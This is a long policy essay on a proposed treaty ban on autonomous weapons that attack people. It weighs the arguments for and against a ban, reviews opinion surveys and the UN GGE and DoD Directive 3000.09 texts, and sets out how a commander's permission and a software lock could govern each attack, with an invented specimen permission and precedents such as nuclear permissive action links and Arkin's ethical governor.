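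Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who opposes a ban, replies in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that designers can find the sources of bias and reduce them. His reply is fair but incomplete, because he doesn't explain how anyone would measure the remaining bias. That would be hard in a war, where nobody may ever establish whether the dead were fighters.

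Outside armed conflict, police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, so a weapon that attacks everyone who fits a profile would almost never be lawful. Human Rights Watch adds that the threat of such weapons could keep people away from peaceful protests. One could object that these concerns justify only a ban on police use, which governments could adopt without restricting their armies. Human Rights Watch wants one treaty to cover both police and military use, partly because it expects weapons developed for war to reach the police.

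Even Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban, were disturbed by how easily terrorists might obtain the technology. They noted reports that Hezbollah had used makeshift armed drones against Israel in 2006. One objection is that such groups ignore treaties. A ban could still reduce the number of finished weapons available to steal or buy, but it would do little to stop a group from adding recognition software to a commercial drone. The risk from armed groups is probably the weakest of the five premises as an argument for a treaty.

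### The case against a ban

The main humanitarian objection to a ban is that a machine might kill fewer innocent people than a frightened soldier would. Deptula points out that autonomous weapons feel no rage or desire for revenge, and that hunger, stress and lack of sleep do not affect their judgement. A drone can also watch a target for hours before it attacks. If such weapons do kill fewer innocent people, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, as Schmitt and Thurnher warned.

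But autonomous weapons should be compared with an operator flying a drone from a distant base, rather than with a frightened soldier. That operator isn't in danger either, and has the same cameras and the same time to watch. A ban would still let the operator attack, using software to help identify civilians. In Deptula's own example, he commanded the patrols over northern Iraq and ordered attacks with inert bombs on air-defence weapons that Iraq had placed near protected sites. The bombs reduced the danger to civilians, but people had chosen the targets, and the targets were objects, so the example shows only that weapons can hit the right spot, which is a different skill from deciding whom to kill.

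Another objection is that armies need to attack infantry, because soldiers on foot hold ground. A force that must assign an operator to each of these attacks will need more people, and the enemy can jam the link between operator and drone. Schmitt and Thurnher add that combat may become too fast for human operators. Deptula argues that Russia and China will develop autonomous weapons regardless, so giving them up would be like giving up modern combat aircraft.

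The argument about speed mainly concerns incoming missiles, which machines could still attack under the ban. Jamming would be a real problem, because a drone that lost its link would have to leave infantry alone. Deptula's comparison with aircraft exaggerates what a country would give up, since a ban on attacking people would not affect autonomous weapons used against ships, tanks or missiles. But if only one side complied, its infantry would face weapons that it could not use in return. A government has to decide whether it can bear that disadvantage, and the answer will depend partly on how long its border is and how many soldiers it has.

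Opponents also say existing law is enough, and that a weapon that could be used lawfully should stay legal even if someone might misuse it. Deptula thinks the Pentagon's directive and its ethical principles for AI supply much of the extra guidance critics want.

The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, and that existing rules do not answer every ethical question. Two governments could apply the rule of distinction to the same infantry-hunting drone, and one could approve it while the other rejected it. A ban would rule it out for both. Schmitt and Thurnher also argued for waiting in 2013 because no fully autonomous weapons had moved beyond the design stage. A decade later, Deptula argued that a ban would be futile because such weapons already existed. Taken together, the two arguments leave no obvious time when a ban would have been timely.

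The ban can also seem arbitrary, because it would spare a lone soldier in a field but not a tank crew. Part of the answer is that a human operator may still attack the soldier. Another part is that civilians rarely drive tanks, so a good tank profile will seldom match a civilian's vehicle, whereas a crude profile of a person matches every civilian. The argument from dignity gives less support for treating the two cases differently. If it is degrading for an algorithm to select someone for death, the tank's crew have much the same complaint, and it makes little difference to them that Canning would call their deaths a secondary consequence.

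A defender of the ban therefore has to choose which argument to rely on. The recognition argument explains why the ban covers attacks on people but not on tanks, but it may weaken as the technology improves. The dignity argument would justify a permanent ban, but probably one that also protected vehicle crews.

The difficulty of recognising protected people seems a better basis for a treaty than dignity, because governments that disagree about dignity can still accept it. This argument also supports combining the ban with the restriction to military objectives by nature, since a machine may find a truck full of refugees as hard to recognise as a surrendering soldier. Drafters who rely on it should be willing to include a review clause and agree in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the ban.

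### What surveys have asked

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because the Martens Clause in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions refers to the "dictates of public conscience". They argue that using weapons the public rejects would violate the clause. Lawyers interpret it in different ways.

Most polls do not ask about human targets. The best-known one, Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), found 61% of adults in 28 countries opposed and 21% in favour. Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, whose question was about weapons that select and attack "targets", which could be people or radars. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 US adults in spring 2025, 48% opposed and 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support rose to 53% if another country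 was building them. "AI-enabled" is even vaguer, since it could describe a weapon for which a human makes every decision.

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in early 2026. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how appropriate it was that an AI-controlled defence system "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". British respondents averaged 3.89, the only national average below the midpoint of 4. Germans averaged 4.15 and Italians 4.65. Respondents in every country rated this use lowest of the six military uses of AI in the survey.

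The same respondents agreed strongly that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, with a British average of 6.13 out of 7. Yet they were close to neutral about a weapon that seems to violate this principle. The wording may explain some of the gap, since "enemy units" could mean tanks and "defence system" sounds protective. Nearly a quarter of the British sample did not rate the weapon.

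The experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues is more relevant to human targets. In June 2022 they asked 999 US adults about a United Nations-mandated force planning to strike a suspected insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village. Respondents chose between a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit and one whose computer program decides. When given no information about error rates, only 7% chose the autonomous drone.

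The odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times as high among respondents who read that it was modestly less likely to mistake civilians for insurgents as among those who read that the risks were equal. In a separate sample of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and being killed by the other, although 41% thought killing by the computer program was less ethical. These respondents apparently had moral objections but seldom expressed them in terms of dignity.

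Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

Surveys of military personnel mostly measure trust in AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, but asked them about AI for strategic decisions. A survey of US service members, reported in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, found that they trusted AI-enhanced systems more when the systems were non-lethal, precise and under human supervision. An older survey, described by Good Authority, found that service members and veterans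 opposed autonomous weapons even more than civilians did. These results don't show whether officers would accept a ban on autonomous attacks on people if it meant sending more of their own soldiers forward.

Even a well-worded survey could not establish whether a drone recognises surrender or whether killing by algorithm is wrong, and it may not measure a settled opinion. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) argues that how stable people's attitudes are depends on moral conviction and on whether they care about the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) criticised an earlier experiment by Horowitz for prompting respondents to think about military usefulness and disregard morality. Telling respondents about error rates could have a similar effect.

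A survey meant to inform this decision should have respondents choose between an autonomous drone that hunts soldiers on foot, some of whom may try to surrender, and a remotely operated drone with the same error rate. Infantry officers should also answer this question.

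## Setting what the commanding officer must approve

Whoever drafts a permission requirement has to decide how much one permission may cover. An officer can approve a strike on one tank beside a bridge, on a column of nine tanks, or on any tank that a weapon finds in a valley before noon. Each strike has an officer's approval on record, but an officer who approves the valley strike does not know which tank the weapon will hit, or whether it will find one. The decision about how much one permission may cover also determines whether a weapon that attacks people falls under the ban.

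### One target, one group or one mission

| | One named target | One attack on a group | A mission within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The tank beside the bridge | The nine tanks on the north road | Any tank in the valley before noon |
| What the officer knows at approval | What the object is, where it is and who is nearby | The group's size, position and surroundings when somebody last saw it | Which kinds of target are lawful and what the area is generally like |
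| What the weapon still determines | Its route, and whether the object in front of it is the approved one | Which members to hit, in what order and when | Whether a target is present, which one to hit, when and where |
| Does the weapon select its own targets? | No | No, if people identified the group | Yes |

Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and singling out the individual object. An officer who approves one target can do all four, but one who approves a mission can decide beforehand that tanks are lawful targets and must leave the weapon to gather the decisive information and single out the tank. Since the duty concerns the actual person or object selected, the officer cannot complete it when signing and has to rely on the weapon's error rate in similar terrain.

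Even permission for one target can leave the weapon's software to choose what to attack. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a truck, the truck drives under some trees, and the drone then detects a similar truck on the far side. If the drone attacks that truck, its software has chosen the target. Permission for a moving target should lapse when the weapon loses track of it, so that the officer has to look again.

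The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) usefully defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, not a particular model of tank. The officer's permission should still describe the group well, giving the number and type of vehicles and the time when somebody last saw them. Otherwise, a permission for "the column on the north road" would cover an ambulance that joined the column after the approval.

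Mission permission is the most contested kind. IHL prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a "specific military objective". SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports disagreement over whether a whole class of targets can be such an objective.

The ICRC took a middle position in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It argued that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. An officer could plausibly meet that standard when approving a mission against warships in a stretch of sea without civilian shipping, but approving the same kind of mission against trucks in a town would be very hard to defend.

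Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a human choose the target by default, perhaps from several that a program suggests, with specific rules stating when less control is enough. A permission requirement could work the same way, with each permission covering one target unless a written exception applies. Defence against incoming missiles is the obvious exception because, as Singapore told the GGE, such threats can arrive within seconds.

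### When permission takes a weapon out of the ban

A weapon falls outside the ban if an officer approves each individual target, even if the targets are people, because the weapon no longer selects them. Approving a mission is not enough, because the weapon still picks the targets within the limits the officer set. A colonel who signs a permission for "armed men in the valley until noon" has therefore authorised a prohibited attack. Under the GGE on LAWS's December draft, a weapon likewise still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

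Under the GGE's characterisation, a weapon with an autonomous mode is autonomous even if an army always uses the mode in which an officer approves each target. A sentry gun with an automatic mode, for example, is autonomous even while that mode is off. The GGE's Chair made this clear in the United Nations session of 4 September 2026. The characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", and the Group had considered and rejected wording based on design purpose or primary function. American policy is similar on this point, because a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior reviews only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously.

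Judging a weapon by its capability is the right approach for a ban, since a soldier can change a setting in seconds. But the manufacturer then has to remove the automatic mode, and the ban's effectiveness depends on how well the command-permission program resists tampering. Capability determines only whether the weapon is autonomous, while its target profiles and use still determine whether it is *anti-personnel*.

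Permission to attack a group of people, such as a platoon, arguably exempts a weapon from the ban too, even though nobody chose the individual soldiers. A drafter could accept such permission only while the officer can see the whole group, and end it once the weapon has to search for anyone.

### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the best-known national policy on these weapons. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not specify when they must exercise this judgement. An officer can satisfy this wording by approving each target, and probably also by approving a day-long mission. The directive separately requires people who authorise or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law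 of war.

The 2012 version's definition of an autonomous weapon referred to intervention "by a human operator", as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reported. The 2023 version drops the word "human", but the change is less significant than it looks because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive also exempts from the senior reviews a narrow set of weapons that attack only equipment. These include operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against urgent or overwhelming attacks, supervised weapons that protect deployed drones, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. The exemption covers the Phalanx when it defends a crewed ship, but not a drone sent out to hunt tanks, even though tanks are equipment.

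Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews whatever they attack, so an American weapon that kills people does not need those reviews if an operator selects every target or specific group of targets. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary approvals, tests and legal reviews. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

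The 2023 text has no separate rule for degraded communications and mentions them only as a possible cause of failure. Under its general rule, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intended must terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input. A drone without a link cannot obtain input, so in that situation it would have to stop. But the rule does not clearly prevent a drone from attacking if it loses its link while still inside its approved area and time. A permission should therefore state what happens when the link fails.

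All this may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. American targeting doctrine has already changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the version approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring alone would not meet a permission requirement, because the attack goes ahead if the human does nothing.

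### The GGE's control measures

The GGE's December draft gives states a list of measures for putting human judgement and control into practice:

- A responsible chain of command and control operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They do this partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
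- The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

A further measure would have confined the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The limits in the second item are almost the same ones a mission permission would specify. But the list does not require an officer to approve each target, or even each mission. A state could write the limits into its standing orders and apply them to every launch. Drafters who want to require permission need to add a clause such as "No attack may begin until an officer in the responsible chain of command has assessed and approved the individual target."

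States argued about this part of the text until the last week. The phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old order could be read as requiring ongoing control over the weapon. Singapore opposed a proposal that humans remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, which it considered impossible in air defence. Bangladesh complained that words such as "can limit" could make safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that must all be met, while the ICRC insisted that autonomous weapons require all of them, though the details vary by case.

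By then the draft no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt were among those who wanted it restored. They were right, because limits on time and area alone do not stop a swarm from destroying forty vehicles in ten minutes.

The Group adopted its report by consensus that week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair presented it the following week to the committee preparing the November review conference, and said that it requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them and includes relevant measures. Russia told the same meeting that states should decide the specific forms of control for themselves. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version omits earlier references to predictability,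 reliability, explainability and traceability. The omission matters most for mission permissions, because an officer who cannot see the target has to rely on the weapon behaving predictably.

Türkiye stated for the record its understanding that the text still allows weapons to perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. Other governments that prefer mission permission will probably read the text the same way.

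### Recording instructions beforehand

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for attacks that leave no time for a decision and for weapon patrols that last for weeks and require almost no decisions. It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

The people who will be accountable for the weapon first work with it in development, simulation, exercises and trials, until they are confident that it can identify legitimate targets. Simulations slow down a fast weapon's decisions so that people can examine each one, and speed up a slow patrol enough to hold their attention. These people then choose which future actions to authorise, with expert advice and without time pressure. The directive records their choices as a kind of contract. After an incident, investigators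 can compare what the weapon did with what the contract allowed.

This gives people more time to think than an officer has with ten seconds and a screen. But they are thinking about situations in general, and no simulation in March can predict that refugees will be on the north road in June. The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because patients make decisions about their own bodies, whereas the people a weapon may kill did not write its directive. And a doctor still interprets the patient's instructions at the bedside. Devitt leaves the specific legal and operational limits to later work, and does not settle whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

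An advance control directive would work best as an outer limit. It could state, for instance, that a certain munition may never operate for more than an hour or within a kilometre of a town. An officer would still give permission on the day, using current information, and could tighten the directive's limits but not loosen them.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go further in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them, and they propose that humans command the machines instead. Their model is mission command, which NATO and many Western armed forces have adopted. The commander explains the purpose, method and desired end state of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues concede that several principles of mission command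 apply to machines only in some contexts.

Mission command is sensible for choosing a drone's route or search pattern, but not for giving permission to kill. A lieutenant ordered to clear a valley understands that the order does not include killing shepherds. The lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order, and may go to prison for obeying one. AI systems are getting better at interpreting instructions, but nobody can court-martial them. A permission should therefore state its limits in terms that software can measure. It should also state the commander's purpose, mainly to help the people who may have to decide whether to withdraw the permission.

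### Who may approve

The ICRC (2026) holds that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out attacks must determine whether those attacks are lawful, and remain accountable for their decisions. The approving officer should therefore be someone with real authority over the attack, rather than whichever technician is at the console.

Neither the American directive nor the GGE's December draft sets a minimum rank. A fixed rank would be easy to check, but a captain in a targeting team may know the weapon much better than a colonel in logistics. A better rule would require the officer to have the authority to order the same attack with ordinary weapons, and a current certificate for this weapon and its software version. The directive is a partial model because it requires the military departments to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities and in exercising judgement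 over the use of force.

Broader permissions should require approval from more senior commanders. A company commander can reasonably approve a strike on a tank in front of the company's own positions. A mission across a whole district should need approval from a commander who is responsible for the whole district, has a legal adviser and knows where the aid convoys are. The drawback is delay. If approval from headquarters takes an hour, units will ask for broad permissions to avoid having to ask again, and the rule will make permissions broader.

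### How permission ends or passes to someone else

A permission should expire when its time runs out, when the weapon has made its last permitted attack or when the weapon leaves the approved area, whichever comes first. Software can check these conditions without a communications link. But it may be unable to detect that a ceasefire has begun or that the officer's information was wrong, so people also need a way to withdraw permission. Extending a permission should require a new approval based on a fresh review of the facts.

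More people should be able to withdraw permission than to grant it. An operator who notices a school bus should not have to find the officer who approved the strike before stopping it. If permission is withdrawn by mistake, the attacker usually just loses a target, although on a ship under missile attack the crew could die. The words "and/or" in the GGE's December draft would allow a weapon that nobody can recall, provided it eventually destroys or deactivates itself. The time limit is the only way to end permission for such a weapon after launch, so it should be short.

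Commanders should name deputies in advance in case they are asleep, travelling or killed when approval is needed, and each deputy should meet the same conditions as the commander. If the approving officer dies or hands over command, a mission permission should lapse unless the successor adopts it. Officers should not be able to delegate approval to software. An officer who lets a program approve every match above 95% confidence has in effect issued a mission permission, even if it is recorded as something else.

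### A specimen permission

This invented example is for a loitering munition that homes on radar emissions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permission | No. 0417, issued at 13:50 on 12 June |
| Approving officer | Lt Col A. Berg, commander, 2nd Strike Battalion; certified on this weapon until 30 September |
| Scope | Mission within limits |
| Purpose | Protect a medical evacuation flight due at 14:15 |
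| Weapon | One loitering munition, serial number 2208, software version 5.1 |
| Target | Air-defence radars whose emissions match library entries R-7 or R-9 |
| Place | Grid 312 648 to grid 352 678, a rectangle of 4 km by 3 km |
| Excluded place | Within 500 m of the farm at grid 340 655 |
| Time | 14:00 to 14:30 |
| Number of attacks | One |
| Information relied on | Drone video from 13:20 to 13:45, showing two radar vehicles in open fields and people only at the farm |
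| Expected civilian harm | None |
| If the link fails | Break off and deactivate |
| Who may withdraw it | Berg, any superior commander, the weapon's operator |
| Deputy | Maj C. Osei, who may narrow or withdraw the permission but not extend it |
| Expiry | 14:30, after one attack, on leaving the rectangle or on withdrawal, whichever is first |

The form's target field contains the weapon's target profile. If Berg had written "enemy radars" instead, the form would have recorded what Berg wanted to attack rather than what the weapon would attack.

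Berg has seen two radar vehicles, but the permission would also cover a third that drove in at 14:10, so it is a mission permission. To make it a group permission, Berg would have to specify the two vehicles, and the weapon would need a way to tell them from the third, which a radar signature alone may not provide. The ban on attacking people does not apply, because the weapon's target profile represents radars.

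If Berg changes only the end time, from 14:30 to 02:00 the next morning, most of the reasoning behind the other entries will no longer hold. The video will be more than twelve hours old when the permission expires, and by then a radar may have moved next to a family sheltering in a field that was empty at 13:45. The evacuation flight will have landed long before, so the military advantage that Berg weighed against the risk to civilians will be gone.

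Changes to other fields have different effects:

| Change to one field | What Berg would then have approved |
|---|---|
| Place: 40 km by 30 km | Attacks anywhere in 1,200 square kilometres, of which Berg has checked 1% |
| Target: any vehicle with a running engine | Attacks on tractors and family cars as well as radar vehicles |
| Target: people carrying rifles | An autonomous attack on people, which the ban would prohibit |
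| Number: eight attacks, with eight munitions | Eight chances of a mistake from a single decision |

If each match had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong strike would rise from 2% with one attack to about 15% with eight. Real errors may not be independent, because one bad entry in the signature library could send all eight munitions to the wrong kind of transmitter.

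The effects of wider limits also multiply. With both the larger rectangle and the later end time, the weapon could attack across a hundred times the area for twenty-four times as long. A rule that capped each field separately might still allow that combination. Drafters could prevent this by capping area multiplied by time, and requiring a more senior commander and more recent information as that product grows.

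## Building the permission requirement into the weapon

A permission like Lt Col Berg's restrains a weapon only if the weapon cannot fire without one. A soldier with a rifle provides that restraint by not pulling the trigger. In an autonomous weapon, the software that recognises a target could also start the attack, so engineers have to put the command-permission program between recognising and firing to block the attack until a commander permits it.

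Engineers have built similar locks into nuclear weapons, air-defence batteries and sentry guns for decades. Governments publish little about how often these locks fail, so the case for a command-permission program depends more on its design than on measured performance.

### From safe to release and back

Engineers can specify the program as six states, with a rule for moving from each one to the next.

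| State | What the program does | What moves it to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Keeps the firing circuit disconnected while the weapon searches | The sensors match a target profile |
| Target proposed | Fixes a description of this target: place, time, sensor data and the profile it matched | The description is complete and the weapon is still tracking the target |
| Permission requested | Sends the description to the officer with a new request number and a deadline | A reply arrives before the deadline |
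| Permission checked | Tests the officer's identity, the message, its limits and its expiry | Every test succeeds |
| Release | Connects the firing circuit for this attack only | The weapon fires, or a few seconds pass |
| Return to safe | Disconnects the circuit, deducts one attack and records what happened | Always |

The program returns to safe after anything that the last column does not list, including a refusal, silence, a garbled or late reply, or a loss of power. This refusal by default keeps the human in the loop rather than on the loop.

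Suppose Berg's munition had to get approval before attacking each radar. At 14:06 it detects a signal that matches library entry R-7, inside the permitted rectangle. The program sends Berg the location, the signal and a picture, and gives Berg 60 seconds to respond. Berg approves after 40 seconds, the tests succeed, the radar is still emitting from the same spot, and the munition dives. If Berg had approved after 70 seconds, the munition would have kept circling and the program would have had to send a new request.

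The same program can enforce a mission permission, which is loaded before launch, so the program skips the request and runs the tests. Inspectors should be careful, because a lock that works perfectly may be enforcing a very loose permission.

It is easy to neglect locking the weapon again after an approved attack. Relocking hardly matters for a munition that destroys itself, but a sentry gun that stays unlocked after its first approved shot can fire at other targets for the rest of the mission without further permission.

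The permission program is safer on a separate processor that controls the firing circuit. If it is part of the targeting software, one fault could cause the weapon to both select the wrong target and fire without permission. A small program with six states is also far easier to test thoroughly than a neural network that recognises tanks.

### What the program checks

Digital signatures are the obvious way for the weapon to check that an approval came from Berg. Berg holds a secret key, perhaps on a card that also needs a PIN, and the weapon holds the matching public key. The weapon's program can use the public key to confirm that a message was signed with Berg's secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an enemy who recovers a crashed munition cannot use the key inside it to approve attacks.

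A valid signature shows only that somebody used Berg's key. That person may not have been Berg, and Berg may no longer have had command that afternoon. The program therefore also needs a current list of officers with authority over this weapon, with an end date for each. Berg's certificate is valid through 30 September, so from 1 October the program should reject even a genuine signature from Berg.

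The approval message should name the weapon, its software version and the request it answers. In Berg's case these are munition 2208, version 5.1 and the request number the program generated at 14:06. Each request has a new number, so an old approval cannot authorise another attack.

The program compares the proposed attack with the limits in the permission, but it can test only what the weapon measures. It can establish that a signal matches R-7 and comes from more than 500 metres outside the farm, but Berg has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is still "none". The program can only make sure that Berg had the chance to do so.

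The weapon needs a reliable clock to enforce a permission's time limit, and it needs to know its own position to enforce a geographic boundary. If the time or position is in doubt, the program should block the attack. This is a military disadvantage, because an enemy could prevent some lawful attacks by jamming satellite navigation.

The program should repeat the tests on limits and expiry immediately before release. A radar vehicle can drive off in the 40 seconds Berg needs to decide, and somebody may withdraw the permission in the meantime.

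### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock on US nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, it prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the correct codes. From the early 1960s, these links increasingly replaced the mechanical combination locks on early nuclear weapons. Each link requires two different codes entered at or nearly at the same time, so no single person can arm the weapon. The codes usually change on a regular schedule.

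The motive for putting locks on nuclear weapons was much the same as for the permission requirement. The United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe, and President Kennedy stopped sending more to NATO allies after a congressional committee reported how poorly the United States controlled them. Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, developed the locks in a hurry. They were first called "prescribed action links", and "prescribed" was changed to "permissive" partly to appease the armed forces. The locks let the United States spread its weapons more widely across Europe and still control them. A command-permission program might similarly make governments more comfortable fielding autonomous weapons in large numbers.

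The mechanism of the modern locks is secret, so the security researcher Steve Bellovin could only speculate about it in his conference talk *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. He also discussed reports that connect the locks with the early history of public-key cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind digital signatures.

The links have two limitations as a model for autonomous weapons. They control who can arm a weapon, but a correct code doesn't confine the weapon to a particular target, place or hour. They also rely on other protections. Under US safety rules, the lock is one measure alongside guards, procedures and other design features, and coded devices are meant to delay an unauthorised person rather than stop one permanently. That delay gives guards time to reach a nuclear bomb in a guarded store, but a loitering munition may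 come down behind enemy lines, where no guards will come.

### Air-defence batteries, sentry guns and Spider

Air-defence systems show that a weapon can find a target and then wait for a human's permission to fire. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found that at least 89 countries have automatic air-defence systems. It described two modes of operation, one with a human in the loop and an automatic mode with a human on the loop. Crews of missile-defence systems such as Patriot choose the mode depending on the threat and circumstances, while the guns that form a ship's last line of defence probably run in automatic mode by default.

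Patriot already has a setting that requires approval, but the crew can switch it off. The permission requirement would make that setting permanent, apart from any written exception for missile defence.

Sentry guns are a more worrying case because their targets are people. By 2017 SIPRI could identify only three models, two of them South Korean. The South Korean army had tried one, the SGR-A1, in Afghanistan and Iraq and had already retired it. The other, the Super aEgis II, went to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it protects air bases and infrastructure. Both were meant for the border with North Korea, but the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the demilitarised zone, and SIPRI reports that neither gun entered service there. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* mentions reports of tests in the zone and says the Super aEgis II can detect people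 and fire at them up to three kilometres away.

The Super aEgis II also has a password lock, which its engineers added to allay fears that the gun would fire on its own without warning, according to Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017). In the engineer's account that Minor and colleagues discussed, these fears came from customers. If that is right, commercial pressure produced a safeguard that no treaty required. But a manufacturer could also omit the lock for a buyer who didn't want it.

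A password is also a weaker safeguard than permission for each target. An operator who unlocks the gun at the start of a night shift has in effect approved a mission that lasts until morning. To meet the permission requirement, the gun would have to lock again after every engagement and require new approval before firing at the next person.

The US Army's Spider munition comes closer to this. Soldiers lay out grenade launchers fitted with tripwires and connect them to a control station. When somebody touches a wire, a signal goes to a soldier at the station, who decides whether to fire. Because the soldier's command sets off the grenades, Spider in this mode is not an anti-personnel mine.

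The dispute concerned a planned option called "battlefield override", which would have let the tripwires fire the grenades without the soldier's command, so that the munitions kept working if the operator died or had to flee. Human Rights Watch objected that it would turn Spider into a mine that its victims set off. The objection was sound, because the Mine Ban Treaty allows a Claymore that a soldier fires by command but bans one that a tripwire sets off. A soldier has to attach a tripwire to a Claymore to make that change, whereas a software command would have been enough for Spider. Under the GGE's characterisation, the option would count even while it was switched off.

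### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a lock that checks the attack itself. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years for the wider project, and that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the result.

Arkin called the lock an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it works through four questions:

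1. Has the weapon identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Does any prohibition apply, such as the rule against attacking hospitals?
3. Do the orders for this mission actually require an attack on such a target?
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would keep civilian harm acceptably low?

An unsatisfactory answer to any of the questions blocks the attack. The third question makes the governor stricter than the law, because an attack must be required as well as permitted.

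Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

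These tests show that the logic runs as the team intended, but not that a drone could tell fighters from mourners, because the targets in the simulation had already been recognised correctly. The team also invented the figures for weapon effects and a table that sets acceptable civilian harm against military necessity on a scale from one to five. Whoever fills in such a table for a real weapon makes the proportionality judgement in advance.

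*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the human part of the system, the "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, operators enter their name, military ID number and date of last training, and a server checks them. They choose from missions that a commander has already approved. The advisor then presents the reasons for using force on that mission one at a time, and operators must accept every one. It also presents any prohibition that has changed since they trained. Finally, they type their names to accept responsibility.

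These checks on identity and training are useful, and a command-permission program could include them. But the operator accepts responsibility before launch, and during the mission the governor determines whether the weapon may fire at a particular target, so in the previous section's terms the operator has approved a mission.

Arkin and colleagues report only one test of the advisor, in which an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both. The team had begun further experiments on the more important question of whether people who use the advisor follow the law more closely.

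One person can override the governor to stop an attack at once, without explanation. Releasing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, who must send separate messages in the right order. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Stopping an attack should be easier than releasing one, just as more people should be able to withdraw a permission than grant one.

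The proposed logic for combining these signals is less satisfactory, because an override reverses the governor's verdict, whichever way it went. An operator might, for example, override the governor's approval of an attack to protect a child. If the governor then detects the child too and changes its verdict to "do not fire", the logic, read literally, would reverse that verdict as well, and the weapon could fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software applies the rule again each time the verdict changes. A command-permission program can avoid the problem with a separate stop signal that nothing else can reverse.

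A governor could still be a good addition to a command-permission program, as long as it can only block attacks. An attack would then need an officer's approval and would also have to pass the governor's check, so an error in the governor could stop an approved attack but could not release a weapon that no officer had approved.

### Two written designs

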